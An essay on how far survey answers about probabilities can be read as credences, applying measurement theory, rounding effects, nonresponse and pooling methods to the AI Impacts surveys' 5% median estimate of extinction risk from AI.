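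The assumption that g never gives the same answer for different credences is an idealisation, because people round. Two people who both answer 5% may have different credences, but a higher answer still indicates a higher credence.

### Taking answers literally

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23.2% and the median is 5%. On the literal reading, both figures correctly describe the group's credences. So does any other arithmetical statement about the answers, such as that the most worried respondent is 18 times as confident of catastrophe as the median respondent.

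The right summary depends on the reader's question. Someone who wants to know what the middle respondent thinks needs the median. Someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's credence will on average end up with the mean, 23.2%, although four of the five respondents gave lower figures. Someone who wants to know how common serious concern is needs the number of respondents above some threshold. Measurement theory can't determine which of these to use, or whether to use the ordinary mean or an alternative to it.

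### One distortion for everybody

Now suppose everybody distorts their credence in the same way. The table shows the credence behind each of the five answers if g were the square root, which inflates small credences, or the square, which shrinks them.

| Answer | Credence if g is the square root | Credence if g is the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 22.4% |
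| 20% | 4% | 44.7% |
| 90% | 81% | 94.9% |
| Mean: 23.2% | Mean: 17.1% | Mean: 35.0% |

In the middle column the mean credence is 17.1%, and a person with that credence would answer 41.3%. We get 41.3% by squaring each answer, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. In the right-hand column we take the square root of each answer, average the roots, and square the result, which gives 12.3%. So the answer that corresponds to the group's mean credence could be 41.3%, 23.2% or 12.3%, depending on the function that relates credence to survey answers, which nobody has observed.

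The median returns to 5% each time because the middle respondent is the same person in every column. The median credence, however, is 0.25% in one column and 22.4% in the other. In every column, half the group is at most as confident as someone who would answer 5%. If another group's median answer is 10%, its median credence is also higher, and the same holds for any other quantile that is one person's actual answer.

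Survey answers do not preserve the ratios between credences. An answer of 20% is four times an answer of 5%, but the underlying credences differ by a factor of 16 in the middle column and 2 in the right-hand column.

Comparisons of differences fail as well, and psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson describes a memory experiment in which two groups try to recall letters after a short delay and again after a longer one. The probability of recall falls by about 25 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B, so A seems to forget faster. Loftus pointed out in 1978 that the probability of recall may be an unknown increasing function of memory strength. Under Mayo-Wilson's illustrative function, memory strength falls more in group B (0.3) than in group A (0.2).

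The same thing can happen with surveys taken a few years apart. Suppose one group's median answer rises from 5% to 10% and another's from 40% to 50%. The second group's answer has risen more, by 10 points rather than 5. But if g squares credence, the first group's median credence has risen by 9.3 points and the second's by only 7.5. Both groups have become more confident, but the answers don't show which group's confidence changed more.

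Loftus's inference would be valid if recall were a linear function of memory strength. If survey answers are likewise a linear function of credence, and people answer 0% when they are certain something won't happen and 100% when they are certain it will, then the literal reading follows, because the only straight line through those two points is r = c.

A shared distortion preserves the number of respondents above a threshold if the threshold is transformed in the same way. Two of the five respondents answered more than 10%, so under any shared distortion exactly two are more confident than somebody who would answer 10%. But the number whose *credence* is above 10% depends on g. It is one if g is the square root, and three if g is the square, with a fourth person at exactly 10%. A headline that two in five respondents "see at least a 10% chance" of catastrophe therefore relies on the literal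 reading. A comparison between groups does not. If more of group X than of group Y answered above 10%, then more of group X has a credence above some threshold, which is unknown but the same for both groups.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews proofs that few summaries pass this test. Suppose a summary treats all respondents alike, changes continuously with their answers, and equals the common answer when everyone agrees. If comparisons between groups must also stay the same under every shared distortion, the summary has to be an *order statistic*, such as the lowest answer, the second lowest or the median.

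With an odd number of answers, the median is the only order statistic that doesn't depend on whether the question is about an event or its opposite. In the example, the second-highest answer for catastrophe is 20%. The same people's matching answers for *no* catastrophe would be 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 10%. The second-highest is now 99%, which corresponds to 1% for catastrophe, but the median is 95%, which still corresponds to 5%.

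### When a comparison of means survives

A shared distortion can reverse the order of two means, but not always. Group X's answers *stochastically dominate* group Y's if, at every threshold, the share of X's answers above it is at least as large as the share of Y's. X's mean credence is at least as high as Y's for every increasing g if and only if X's answers stochastically dominate Y's. Larroulet Philippi credits this result to Hadar and Russell (1969). For surveys, where the number of answers is finite, the proof takes only a few steps.

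Let t₀ < t₁ < … < tₖ be the distinct answers given by members of either group. Let Xⱼ and Yⱼ be the shares of groups X and Y that answered tⱼ or more. Let sⱼ = h(tⱼ) − h(tⱼ₋₁) be the rise in credence from one answer to the next. Every sⱼ is positive because h is increasing.

1. A person's credence is h(t₀) plus all the rises up to that person's own answer.
2. A share Xⱼ of group X gets as far as rise j, so the group's mean credence is h(t₀) + s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + … + sₖXₖ. The formula for Y is the same with Yⱼ in place of Xⱼ.
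3. Subtracting, X's mean credence minus Y's is s₁(X₁ − Y₁) + … + sₖ(Xₖ − Yₖ).
4. If X dominates Y, no bracket is negative, so the total is not negative either, whatever the rises are.
5. If X does not dominate Y, some bracket is negative, say the one for rise m. Choose an h that makes rise m equal to 1 and every other rise equal to a tiny number ε. No bracket is larger than 1, so the total is at most (Xₘ − Yₘ) + (k − 1)ε, which is negative once ε is small enough. Shrinking all the rises in proportion keeps the credences between 0 and 1 without changing the sign. Under this h, Y has the higher mean.

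When groups X and Y are the same size, we can check for dominance by sorting each group's answers and comparing the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. X dominates Y if its answer is at least as high in every pair.

Larroulet Philippi finds dominance in happiness data that Richard Easterlin published in 1974. In the highest American income group, 4% said they were "not very happy" and 41% said they were at most "fairly happy". In the lowest group, the figures were 13% and 68%. The richer group has the higher average under any scoring of the three possible answers that gives happier answers higher scores. In Mayo-Wilson's more extreme example, every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on another. The first team has the faster average time, even if the officials recorded only the finishing order.

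For a case without dominance, let X be the five respondents above and let Y answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Mean answer | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Mean credence if g is the square | 35.0% | 37.9% |

X has the higher mean answer only because of the person who said 90%. Y's answer is higher in each of the other four pairs. Groups with identical distributions of credences would have produced identical distributions of answers, so the difference in means shows that the groups' credences are distributed differently, but not which group is more confident on average.

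Larroulet Philippi argues that researchers who stop here are too cautious, because they rarely know *nothing* about the distortion. In the example, step 3 of the proof says that X has the higher mean credence exactly when the gap in credence between answers of 50% and 90% is larger than two other gaps put together, the one between 0.1% and 10% and the one between 20% and 30%. A reader can have an opinion about that without knowing g. Let K be the condition on the gaps and H the hypothesis that X is more confident on average. If the two are independent before the reader sees the answers, then afterwards

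P(H) becomes P(H)P(K) / [P(H)P(K) + P(not H)P(not K)].

A reader who starts out undecided about H and thinks K is 80% likely should end up 80% confident of H. The answers support H whenever the reader thinks K more likely than not.

Staying neutral about every such condition, by giving each a probability of 50%, is incoherent. If X's top answer had been 95% instead of 90%, the first gap would have been larger and K would have been easier to satisfy, so K can't have a probability of 50% in both cases.

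Even the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the standard textbook example of an ordinal scale, gives more information than rank order. Friedrich Mohs tested minerals with a file as well as by scratching them against each other, and chose ten standards so that the steps between them would be roughly comparable. In later measurements, each step was about 60% larger than the one before, except for the last, which was much larger.

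Survey respondents have seen percentages before, at least in weather forecasts, so some distortions are much less plausible than others. Shared distortion is best treated as a worst case. A conclusion that holds even then needs no further defence on this point. Any other conclusion needs an argument, supported by evidence, about how people use the numbers, because the format of a question alone (percentages or "1 in X") may change the answers.

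### A distortion for each person

Shared distortion is a strong assumption. One person may write 20% to mean "I'd be surprised", and another to mean one chance in five. If each person has their own g, any set of answers strictly between 0% and 100% is compatible with any set of credences strictly between 0 and 1. The respondent who answered 1% could be more confident of catastrophe than the one who answered 90%. Medians, quantiles and dominance between groups are then not preserved, because each depends on comparing different people's answers.

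Marichal and Mesiar report an equally restrictive theorem for this case. The only continuous summaries whose comparisons still hold are those that depend on a single respondent's answer and those that are constant whatever anyone answers. A summary that treats all respondents alike must therefore be a constant, which is useless.

Much milder differences between people are enough to upset a mean. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, considers raters whose scales differ only in their units. Suppose Ann gives 2% for a catastrophe from AI and 1% for one from nuclear war, while Bob gives 10% and 12%. The mean is higher for nuclear war, at 6.5% against 6%. If Ann's answers are literal but Bob's are ten times his credences, the mean credences are 1.5% for AI and 1.1% for nuclear war, so the order reverses. (Geometric means, which multiply the answers instead of adding them, would keep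 their order here, because Bob's factor of ten cancels.)

Ann still thinks AI is the likelier cause of catastrophe, and Bob still thinks nuclear war is. Comparisons between one person's answers remain valid as long as that person uses the same g for both questions, and so do counts of those comparisons, such as "60% of respondents think AI is more dangerous than nuclear war". The same is true of changes over time. If Ann's answer rises from 2% to 5% and she hasn't changed how she uses the numbers, she now thinks catastrophe is more likely than she did before, and a survey can count how many people moved in each direction.

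Such counts don't contradict the theorem, because they don't give each risk a score. The majority rankings can even form a cycle. Suppose one respondent ranks the risks, from most to least likely, as AI, pandemics, war; a second as pandemics, war, AI; and a third as war, AI, pandemics. Then two of the three think AI is more likely than pandemics, two think pandemics are more likely than war, and two think war is more likely than AI.

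Comparing a catastrophe with a lottery draw also involves only one person's beliefs, so a survey could ask for the comparison directly. The number of people who think a catastrophe is more likely than drawing one named ticket out of 20 means the same thing whatever percentage each of them would have typed.

The distortion between belief and survey answer is probably partly shared and partly personal. Larroulet Philippi points out that variation in this distortion between people biases a comparison of averages only if it differs systematically between the groups. If some members of both groups use high numbers loosely, the comparison becomes noisier but isn't biased towards either group. The risk of bias is greater when one group has long practice with small probabilities and the other has none.

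### The fixed point at 50%

One more assumption rescues a claim about the absolute level of credence. Suppose that people treat an event and its complement symmetrically, so that somebody who would answer 5% for a catastrophe would answer 95% for no catastrophe. In symbols,

g(1 − c) = 1 − g(c).

Setting c = 1/2 gives g(1/2) = 1 − g(1/2), so g(1/2) = 1/2. Since g is increasing, a person's answer is on the same side of 50% as their credence. This holds even if each person has a different g. Exactly one of the five respondents therefore thinks a catastrophe more likely than not. The group's median credence is below 50%, because most of its members have credences below 50%.

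The result is less surprising given that "more likely than not" compares one person's credence in the event with their credence in its complement. If we assume symmetry, we can make that comparison from a single answer.

Symmetry excludes some distortions, such as reporting the square root of one's credence. A person with a credence of 50% would then answer 70.7% for a catastrophe and 70.7% for no catastrophe, which adds up to 141.4%. But symmetry allows many other distortions, and 50% is the only threshold it preserves. For example, if the odds people report are the square root of the odds they believe, the distortion is symmetric, yet an answer of 5% comes from a credence of about 0.3%.

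Researchers can test the assumption by asking the same people about the event and its complement, some time apart, and checking whether the answers add up to 100%. The assumption fails for anyone who writes 50% to mean "I have no idea". Those answers also distort counts of responses at "50% or more".

### Which claims survive

A "yes" in the table means that if the statement is true of the answers, it is also true of the credences. For medians, this assumes that each group's median is one person's actual answer.

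| Statement | Literal reading | Shared distortion | Personal distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is 23.2% | yes | no | no |
| X has a higher mean than Y | yes | only if X dominates Y | no |
| The median is 5% | yes | only as "the middle person would answer 5%" | no |
| X has a higher median (or other quantile) than Y | yes | yes | no |
| X is twice as confident as Y, or 10 points more confident | yes | no | no |
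| X's median rose by more points than Y's | yes | no | no |
| Ann is more confident than Bob | yes | yes | no |
| 40% of respondents are above 10% | yes | only as "above somebody who would answer 10%" | no |
| A larger share of X than of Y is above 10% | yes | only with the same moved threshold | no |
| Ann thinks AI twice as likely as war to cause a catastrophe | yes | no | no |
| Ann thinks AI likelier than war to cause a catastrophe | yes | yes | yes |
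| 60% of respondents think AI likelier than war to cause a catastrophe | yes | yes | yes |
| 20% of respondents think a catastrophe more likely than not | yes | if g is symmetric | if every g is symmetric |

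## The 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys

One of the most quoted numbers about AI risk is 5%, the median probability that AI researchers gave for human extinction or something comparably bad. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The organisers wrote to everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR, about 20,000 researchers in total. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, from NeurIPS and ICML only.

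Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. In the first, which we call the outcomes question, they assumed that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

At the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three other questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same result, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The words in between differed:

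- General question: "future AI advances causing"
- Control question: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing"
- Century question: the same words as the general question, with "within the next 100 years" added at the end

The table gives the medians, with the number of answers in brackets. The shares in the last column come from the journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

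| Question | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Share answering 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 5% | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) | 38% |
| General | not asked | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 47% |
| Control | not asked | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 51% |
| Century | not asked | not asked | 5% (655) | 41% |

The 2024 results are long overdue. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that they were "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a betting market on the results was still waiting for them and extended the deadline of the market, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). In November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers.

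Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result can't confirm or revise the 5% median because it counts policy preferences. One researcher can favour a slowdown at a credence of 1% while another opposes it at 20%.

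### The middle respondent

The general question had 1,321 answers in 2023, so its median is the 661st answer in order of size. On the literal reading, the person who gave that answer has a credence of 5%, at least half the respondents have a credence of 5% or more, and at least half have a credence of 5% or less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of respondents gave 5% or more. It could have reported just as accurately that half gave 5% or less, which sounds much less alarming.

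If all respondents distort their credences in the same way when they answer, the 5% median shows only that half of them are at least as confident as somebody who would answer 5%. The credence behind that answer could be higher or lower than 5%, though Grace doubts that it is far lower, because people with a minuscule number in mind would more naturally type 0% or 1%. If each respondent distorts their credence differently, the median doesn't support even this weaker claim.

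If people treat an event and its complement symmetrically, the answers show that at least three-quarters of the respondents think extinction or disempowerment by AI less likely than not, even if each of them distorts probabilities in a different way. Grace and colleagues give an interquartile range of 19 points for the general question, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile is somewhere between 0% and the median of 5%, so the 75th is between 19% and 24%. At least three-quarters of the respondents therefore answered 24% or lower, well below 50%.

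Comparing the researchers with other groups requires more assumptions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 241 language models answered the general question with a median of 10%. The claim that this is twice the researchers' median of 5% assumes that both groups' answers can be read literally as probabilities. The claim that it is higher assumes that people and language models distort probabilities in the same way, which is a lot to assume. Even if they do, the models' answers are not higher across the whole distribution. About 95% of them were at or below 15.8%, whereas a quarter of the researchers answered 19% or more.

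### Round numbers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that respondents to the extinction questions could type any number. The format therefore did not push them towards 5% or 10%, but people tend to pick round numbers when they estimate probabilities, and every median in the table is a round number.

A small number of changed answers can move the median a lot. In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 respondents to the general question, or about 621 people, answered 10% or more. A median of 10% requires 661. If about 40 respondents (3% of the group) had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by about 0.15 percentage points.

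A median can also stay the same when the distribution of answers changes a lot. The share of respondents answering 10% or more is 38% for the outcomes question and 47% for the general question, yet both medians are 5%. For the control question, the share is 51%, only four points higher than for the general question, but the median is 10%.

Rounding matters for credences too. Suppose everyone reports their credence honestly but rounds it to the nearest of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Then anyone with a credence between 3% and 7.5% answers 5%, so if the median answer is 5%, the median credence could be anywhere in that range. A rise in the median answer from 5% to 10% might reflect a rise in the median credence from 7.4% to 7.6%.

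When the number of answers is even, the median also depends on the scale used to average the middle two. If those are 5% and 10%, their midpoint is 7.5% in percentages, 7.1% in log-odds, and 6.7% in the form "1 in X" (halfway between 1 in 20 and 1 in 10 is 1 in 15). If all the answers are distorted in the same way, none of these midpoints is more correct than the others. Organisers can avoid the choice by publishing both middle answers.

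Averaging the two middle answers could have affected only two of the medians in 2022 and 2023. It made no difference to the 5% median for the 2023 outcomes question, which had 2,704 answers. Because 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more, both middle answers were at least 5%, so they could average 5% only if both were exactly 5%. The 2022 control question had 162 answers. Its median of 10% probably comes from two answers of 10%, but it could be the average of, say, 8% and 12%.

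### From narrower events to the general risk

Grace draws a single conclusion from the three extinction questions, that the median view puts the general risk at 5% or more. The AI Impacts FAQ argues that a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance that it ever happens, and that a 5% chance from a more specific version of the problem implies at least a 5% chance from all versions together.

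This is logically sound. Let B be the general event that AI advances at some time cause extinction or disempowerment, and let N be a narrower event, such as the same thing within 100 years. N can't happen without B, so anyone whose credences fit a probability function and who gives N at least 5% must give B at least 5%. Since the medians were 5% or more, at least 661 of the 1,321 people who received the general question answered 5% or more, as did at least 331 of the 661 who received the control question and 328 of the 655 who received the century question. That makes at least 1,320 of 2,637, just over half. In a footnote Grace extends the conclusion to "the whole group", but the count supports it only for just over half.

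To reach credences from answers, the argument needs further assumptions:

- On the literal reading, it works as it stands for respondents whose beliefs respect inclusion.
- Under a shared distortion, at least half the respondents are as confident of B as somebody who would answer 5%.
- Under personal distortions, somebody who answered 5% for N would still answer at least 5% for B, so at least half the group would answer 5% or more to the general question. This is a prediction about answers, and it leaves open how confident anybody is.

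The argument requires less than the literal reading. It sets only a lower limit, so people who understate their credences don't weaken it. It fails if too many people with credences below 5% answer 5% or more, which can happen through ordinary rounding. On the outcomes question, 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more and 37.8% answered 10% or more, so 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%. If four in ten of that group had rounded up from below 5%, fewer than half of all respondents would have a credence of at least 5% in an extremely bad outcome.

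Extinction is narrower than "extinction or disempowerment", so a median of 5% for the pair sets no minimum for extinction alone. A respondent could give 5% to permanent disempowerment and almost nothing to extinction. Grace concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, and mentions that some respondents commented on risks other than extinction.

### Why the control question got a higher median

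When applied to the control question, the same argument implies too high a median for the general question. The control question's median was 10%, and losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the general question's median should be at least 10%, but it was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

A single person with both opinions would be incoherent, because they would have to assign a probability of 5% − 10% = −5% to extinction or disempowerment by AI that remains under human control, for instance through its use in a war. But each respondent received only one of the questions. The conflicting answers came from two randomly chosen groups, so they could differ by chance, depending on who was in which group.

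We can estimate how large such an accident would have to be. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ that answered 10% or more, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

The standard error of the difference between 47% of 1,321 respondents and 51.4% of 661 is 2.4 percentage points. The observed difference of 4.4 points is 1.85 times as large. If the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 15 surveys. By this measure, the anomaly could easily be noise.

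The means make noise a less likely explanation. In 2023 the mean was 19.4% for the control question and 16.2% for the other, a gap of 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was in the same direction. Using means is harmless here because the test is only whether the two sets of answers are distributed alike. Logic requires the control question to get the lower answers, so if respondents judged coherently, chance must also have hidden a difference in that direction.

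Rounding explains why a small gap looks like a doubling. Of the 661 respondents to the control question, 340 answered 10% or more, and the median would have dropped below 10% if ten of them had answered less than that. But rounding doesn't explain why the 75th percentile was also higher for the control question. The interquartile range for that question was 29 points, so by the reasoning used above for the general question, its 75th percentile was between 29% and 39%, compared with between 19% and 24% for the general question.

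The remaining explanation is the wording. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes a way for the disaster to happen, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one. Some respondents may also have read the control question as asking, "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" A higher answer to that question would be coherent.

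The outcomes question is further evidence that wording and format matter. "Extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as "extinction or disempowerment", and respondents had to assume that human-level machines will exist, which if anything should raise the probability. Yet only 38% answered 10% or more, against 47% for the general question. The samples are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. A respondent could consistently give a lower probability on the outcomes question if they didn't regard every kind of disempowerment as extremely bad, or if they feared less advanced AI. But people probably assign less to the worst outcome when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it separately.

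The anomaly is therefore most likely a real effect of wording, magnified by respondents' use of round numbers. If so, the control group's answers are poor support for a minimum on the general risk, because these respondents might have given lower numbers to the broader question. By contrast, the century question is narrower than the general question and, as expected, got fewer answers of 10% or more (41% against 47%). Grace's "5% or more" doesn't depend on the control group, since the general question itself had a median of 5%.

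A future survey could settle this by asking the same people both questions and counting how many rate the narrower event as more likely. That comparison would be valid even if every respondent used percentages differently.

### Counting answers of 10% or more

Grace and colleagues also report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the shares for the three extinction questions as the respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. The difference matters because many respondents gave round numbers, and those who answered exactly 10% belong only in the first count.

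The 51.4% of the control group must include people who typed 10%, because the group's median answer was exactly 10%. If 51.4% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%. A chart caption in the preprint, "10% or higher", is therefore the correct description.

Read literally, the share of respondents who answer 10% or more is the share with credences of at least 10%. Honest rounding makes this figure too high. Someone with a credence of 8% may round up to 10% and be included, but nobody with a credence of 10% or more needs to round to below 10%, because 10% is itself a round number. Counting only answers *above* 10% makes the figure too low, because it leaves out anyone who rounds 12% down to 10%. The share of people with credences above 10% lies between the two figures, and organisers could show how much the rounding matters by publishing both.

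If all respondents distort their credences in the same way when they report them, then 47% of those who answered the general question are at least as confident as someone who would answer 10%, but we can't infer any particular credence from their answers. If the distortion varies from person to person, we can't make even that comparison.

### Stability since 2016

The median answer to the outcomes question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. That drop is more than four standard errors, so chance alone almost certainly does not explain the difference between the two sets of respondents. The expansion from two venues to six is an unlikely cause, because Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues.

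The median was 5% in both surveys despite the drop. In 2022, about 268 of the 559 respondents answered 10% or more. If just another dozen of them had, researchers' median estimate of the risk would have been 10% that year and would have halved by the 2023 survey.

The median answer did not change, but it doesn't follow that researchers' confidence in a catastrophe did not change. The other answers suggest that confidence fell, in the sense that a smaller share of the 2023 group was at least as confident as somebody who would answer 10%. This conclusion holds even if all respondents distorted their answers in the same way, as long as the distortion was the same in both years.

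The medians and interquartile ranges for the general and control questions were the same in both years, but the matching medians are weak evidence of stability because the 2022 groups had only 149 and 162 members. With 149 answers, the standard error on a share near 50% is about four percentage points. If 47% of all researchers would have answered 10% or more in 2022, as in the 2023 sample, a group of that size could easily have produced a median of 10%.

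Grace and colleagues cite an outlier, a 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in which the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Taken literally, that is less than half the ESPAI figure, but 2% is also a common round answer, and a modest difference between the groups could have produced the lower median.

### Researchers who didn't answer

The claim that the median researcher, and not just the median respondent, gives 5% rests on the sampling assumption that those who took part resemble the 85% who didn't. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was invited in 2023, read the questions, objected to how they were framed and declined. If many researchers who think the risk is negligible also declined, the published numbers are too high.

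A large sample doesn't prevent this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%.

Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and that respondents received $50, so people had a reason to take part whatever they thought of the risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. The median answer to the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

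These replies are good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers dominated the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said that such impacts particularly interested them. Even if all of them answered 5% or more on the outcomes question, excluding them would leave 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more, so the median would not fall below 5%.

The replies are less convincing against the possibility that unworried researchers quietly declined to take part. On the outcomes question, 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more and 42.2% answered less. If researchers in the lower group were 42.2/57.8, or 73%, as likely to take part as those in the upper group, the two groups would be equally large among everyone invited. Any lower rate would put the median for all invited researchers below 5%. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, so differences of that size do occur.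 Nobody has shown that opinion about AI risk had a comparable effect on participation, and the vague invitation makes a large effect less likely. More and less engaged respondents had the same median, but this doesn't rule out a large effect, because groups with quite different answers can share a median of 5%.

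## The 16% mean and other ways to average

The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Either figure could appear in a headline as "the average AI researcher's" estimate, but the mean is more than three times the median. The table compares the 2023 medians with the means that Grace and colleagues published.

| Question | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2023 |
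|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Control | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Century | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 14% | 9.0% | 5% |

The mean is also above the median among AI safety leaders, and both figures are higher. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security brought together people who lead work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. In a February 2026 survey of 59 of them, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Neither figure estimates what AI experts in general believe, because people who think such risks are tiny seldom build careers on them.

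### How a few high answers raise the mean

In 2023 the lower half of the researchers answered 5% or less to the general question, so their answers contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The upper half's answers contributed at least 13.7 points and averaged at least 27%.

The highest answers raise the mean considerably. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about 66 people, or one respondent in 20, answered 70% or more. If those 66 had answered 5% instead, the mean would have fallen by more than three percentage points and the median would have stayed at 5%.

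At the summit, nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more, and nobody answered below 5%. The mean exceeded the median by 9 points, nearly as much as the researchers' 11. But the summit mean was only 1.4 times the median, compared with 3.2 times for the researchers.

The mean and the median can also rank two groups in opposite orders. The language models' answers to the general question have a higher median than the researchers' (10% against 5%) but a lower mean (10.2% against 16.2%).

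### Choosing a scale before averaging

Suppose every answer is an exact and honest credence. "The average credence" is still an incomplete description, because an average needs a scale. One could convert the answers to odds, average those, and convert the result back to a probability. In general, choose a function f that always increases or always decreases, and compute

M = f⁻¹( [f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(pₙ)] / n ),

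where f⁻¹ is f run backwards. Combining several people's probabilities into one is known as *pooling*, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this family of methods quasi-arithmetic pooling. Every member of the family gives a result between the lowest answer and the highest. The table applies five of them to answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

| What is averaged | f(p) | Result |
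|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | p | 23.2% |
| Odds in favour | p/(1 − p) | 65.1% |
| Odds against | (1 − p)/p | 0.4% |
| Log-odds | log[p/(1 − p)] | 6.1% |
| Logarithms of probabilities | log p | 3.9% |

Averaging log-odds amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.065, which corresponds to a probability of 6.1%.

The two rows for plain odds average the same beliefs but give 65% and 0.4%, only because one uses the odds for a catastrophe and the other uses the odds against it. (Averaging the X in "1 in X" also gives 0.4%, because the odds against are always X − 1.) It is reasonable to require that an average not depend on whether the question is about a catastrophe or its absence. Averaging probabilities or log-odds meets this requirement, since swapping the event for its opposite turns p into 1 − p and reverses the sign of the log-odds.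 The method in the last row does not, because it gives 3.9% for a catastrophe and 59.6% for no catastrophe, which add up to only 63.5%. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 100% gives 6.1% for a catastrophe, the same as averaging log-odds.

Averaging probabilities is called *linear pooling*, and averaging log-odds is called *logarithmic* or *geometric pooling*. They are the two best-studied ways to combine probabilities. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) includes an annotated bibliography of what was already a large literature on such methods.

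Multiplying f by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves M unchanged, because both changes cancel when the average is converted back. Choosing an average therefore means choosing an interval scale for credence, which determines which differences count as equal. For the ordinary mean, the step from 1% to 2% equals the step from 50% to 51%. For the average of log-odds, that same step equals the step from 50% to about 67%, because both roughly double the odds.

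The choice of averaging method can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose three people in one group have credences of 1%, 1% and 40%, and everyone in another group has a credence of 8%. The first group's mean is 14%, which is higher than the second group's 8%, but its log-odds average is only 3.9%. On either scale, the first group has the higher average exactly when the step from 8% to 40% is more than twice as large as the step from 1% to 8%. In percentage points, these steps are 32 and 7. In log-odds they are almost equal, because going from 8% to 40% multiplies the odds by 7.7 and going from 1% to 8% multiplies them by 8.6.

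Neither group stochastically dominates the other, so an unknown distortion between beliefs and answers could have produced the same reversal. But here everything about the six people is known, so better questionnaires would not help. A reader who wants a single number for each group has to decide what they will use it for.

### Averaging probabilities

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, ask what conditions a good pooling method should meet. One candidate is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Another is that if all the members have the same opinions, the group should have those opinions too. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling, with equal or unequal weights, is the only method that meets both conditions. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, and Kevin McConway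 in 1981.

The heart of the argument is short. Let D be the rule that turns the members' probabilities for an event into the group's probability. Take two events that cannot both happen, and let x and y be the lists of the members' probabilities for them. Each member's probability for "one or the other" is the sum of that member's two numbers. The group's probabilities must add up in the same way, so

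D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).

The only non-negative functions with this property are weighted sums of the members' numbers, with fixed weights. The condition about unanimous groups makes the weights sum to 1, and treating all members alike makes the weights equal, so the result is the ordinary mean.

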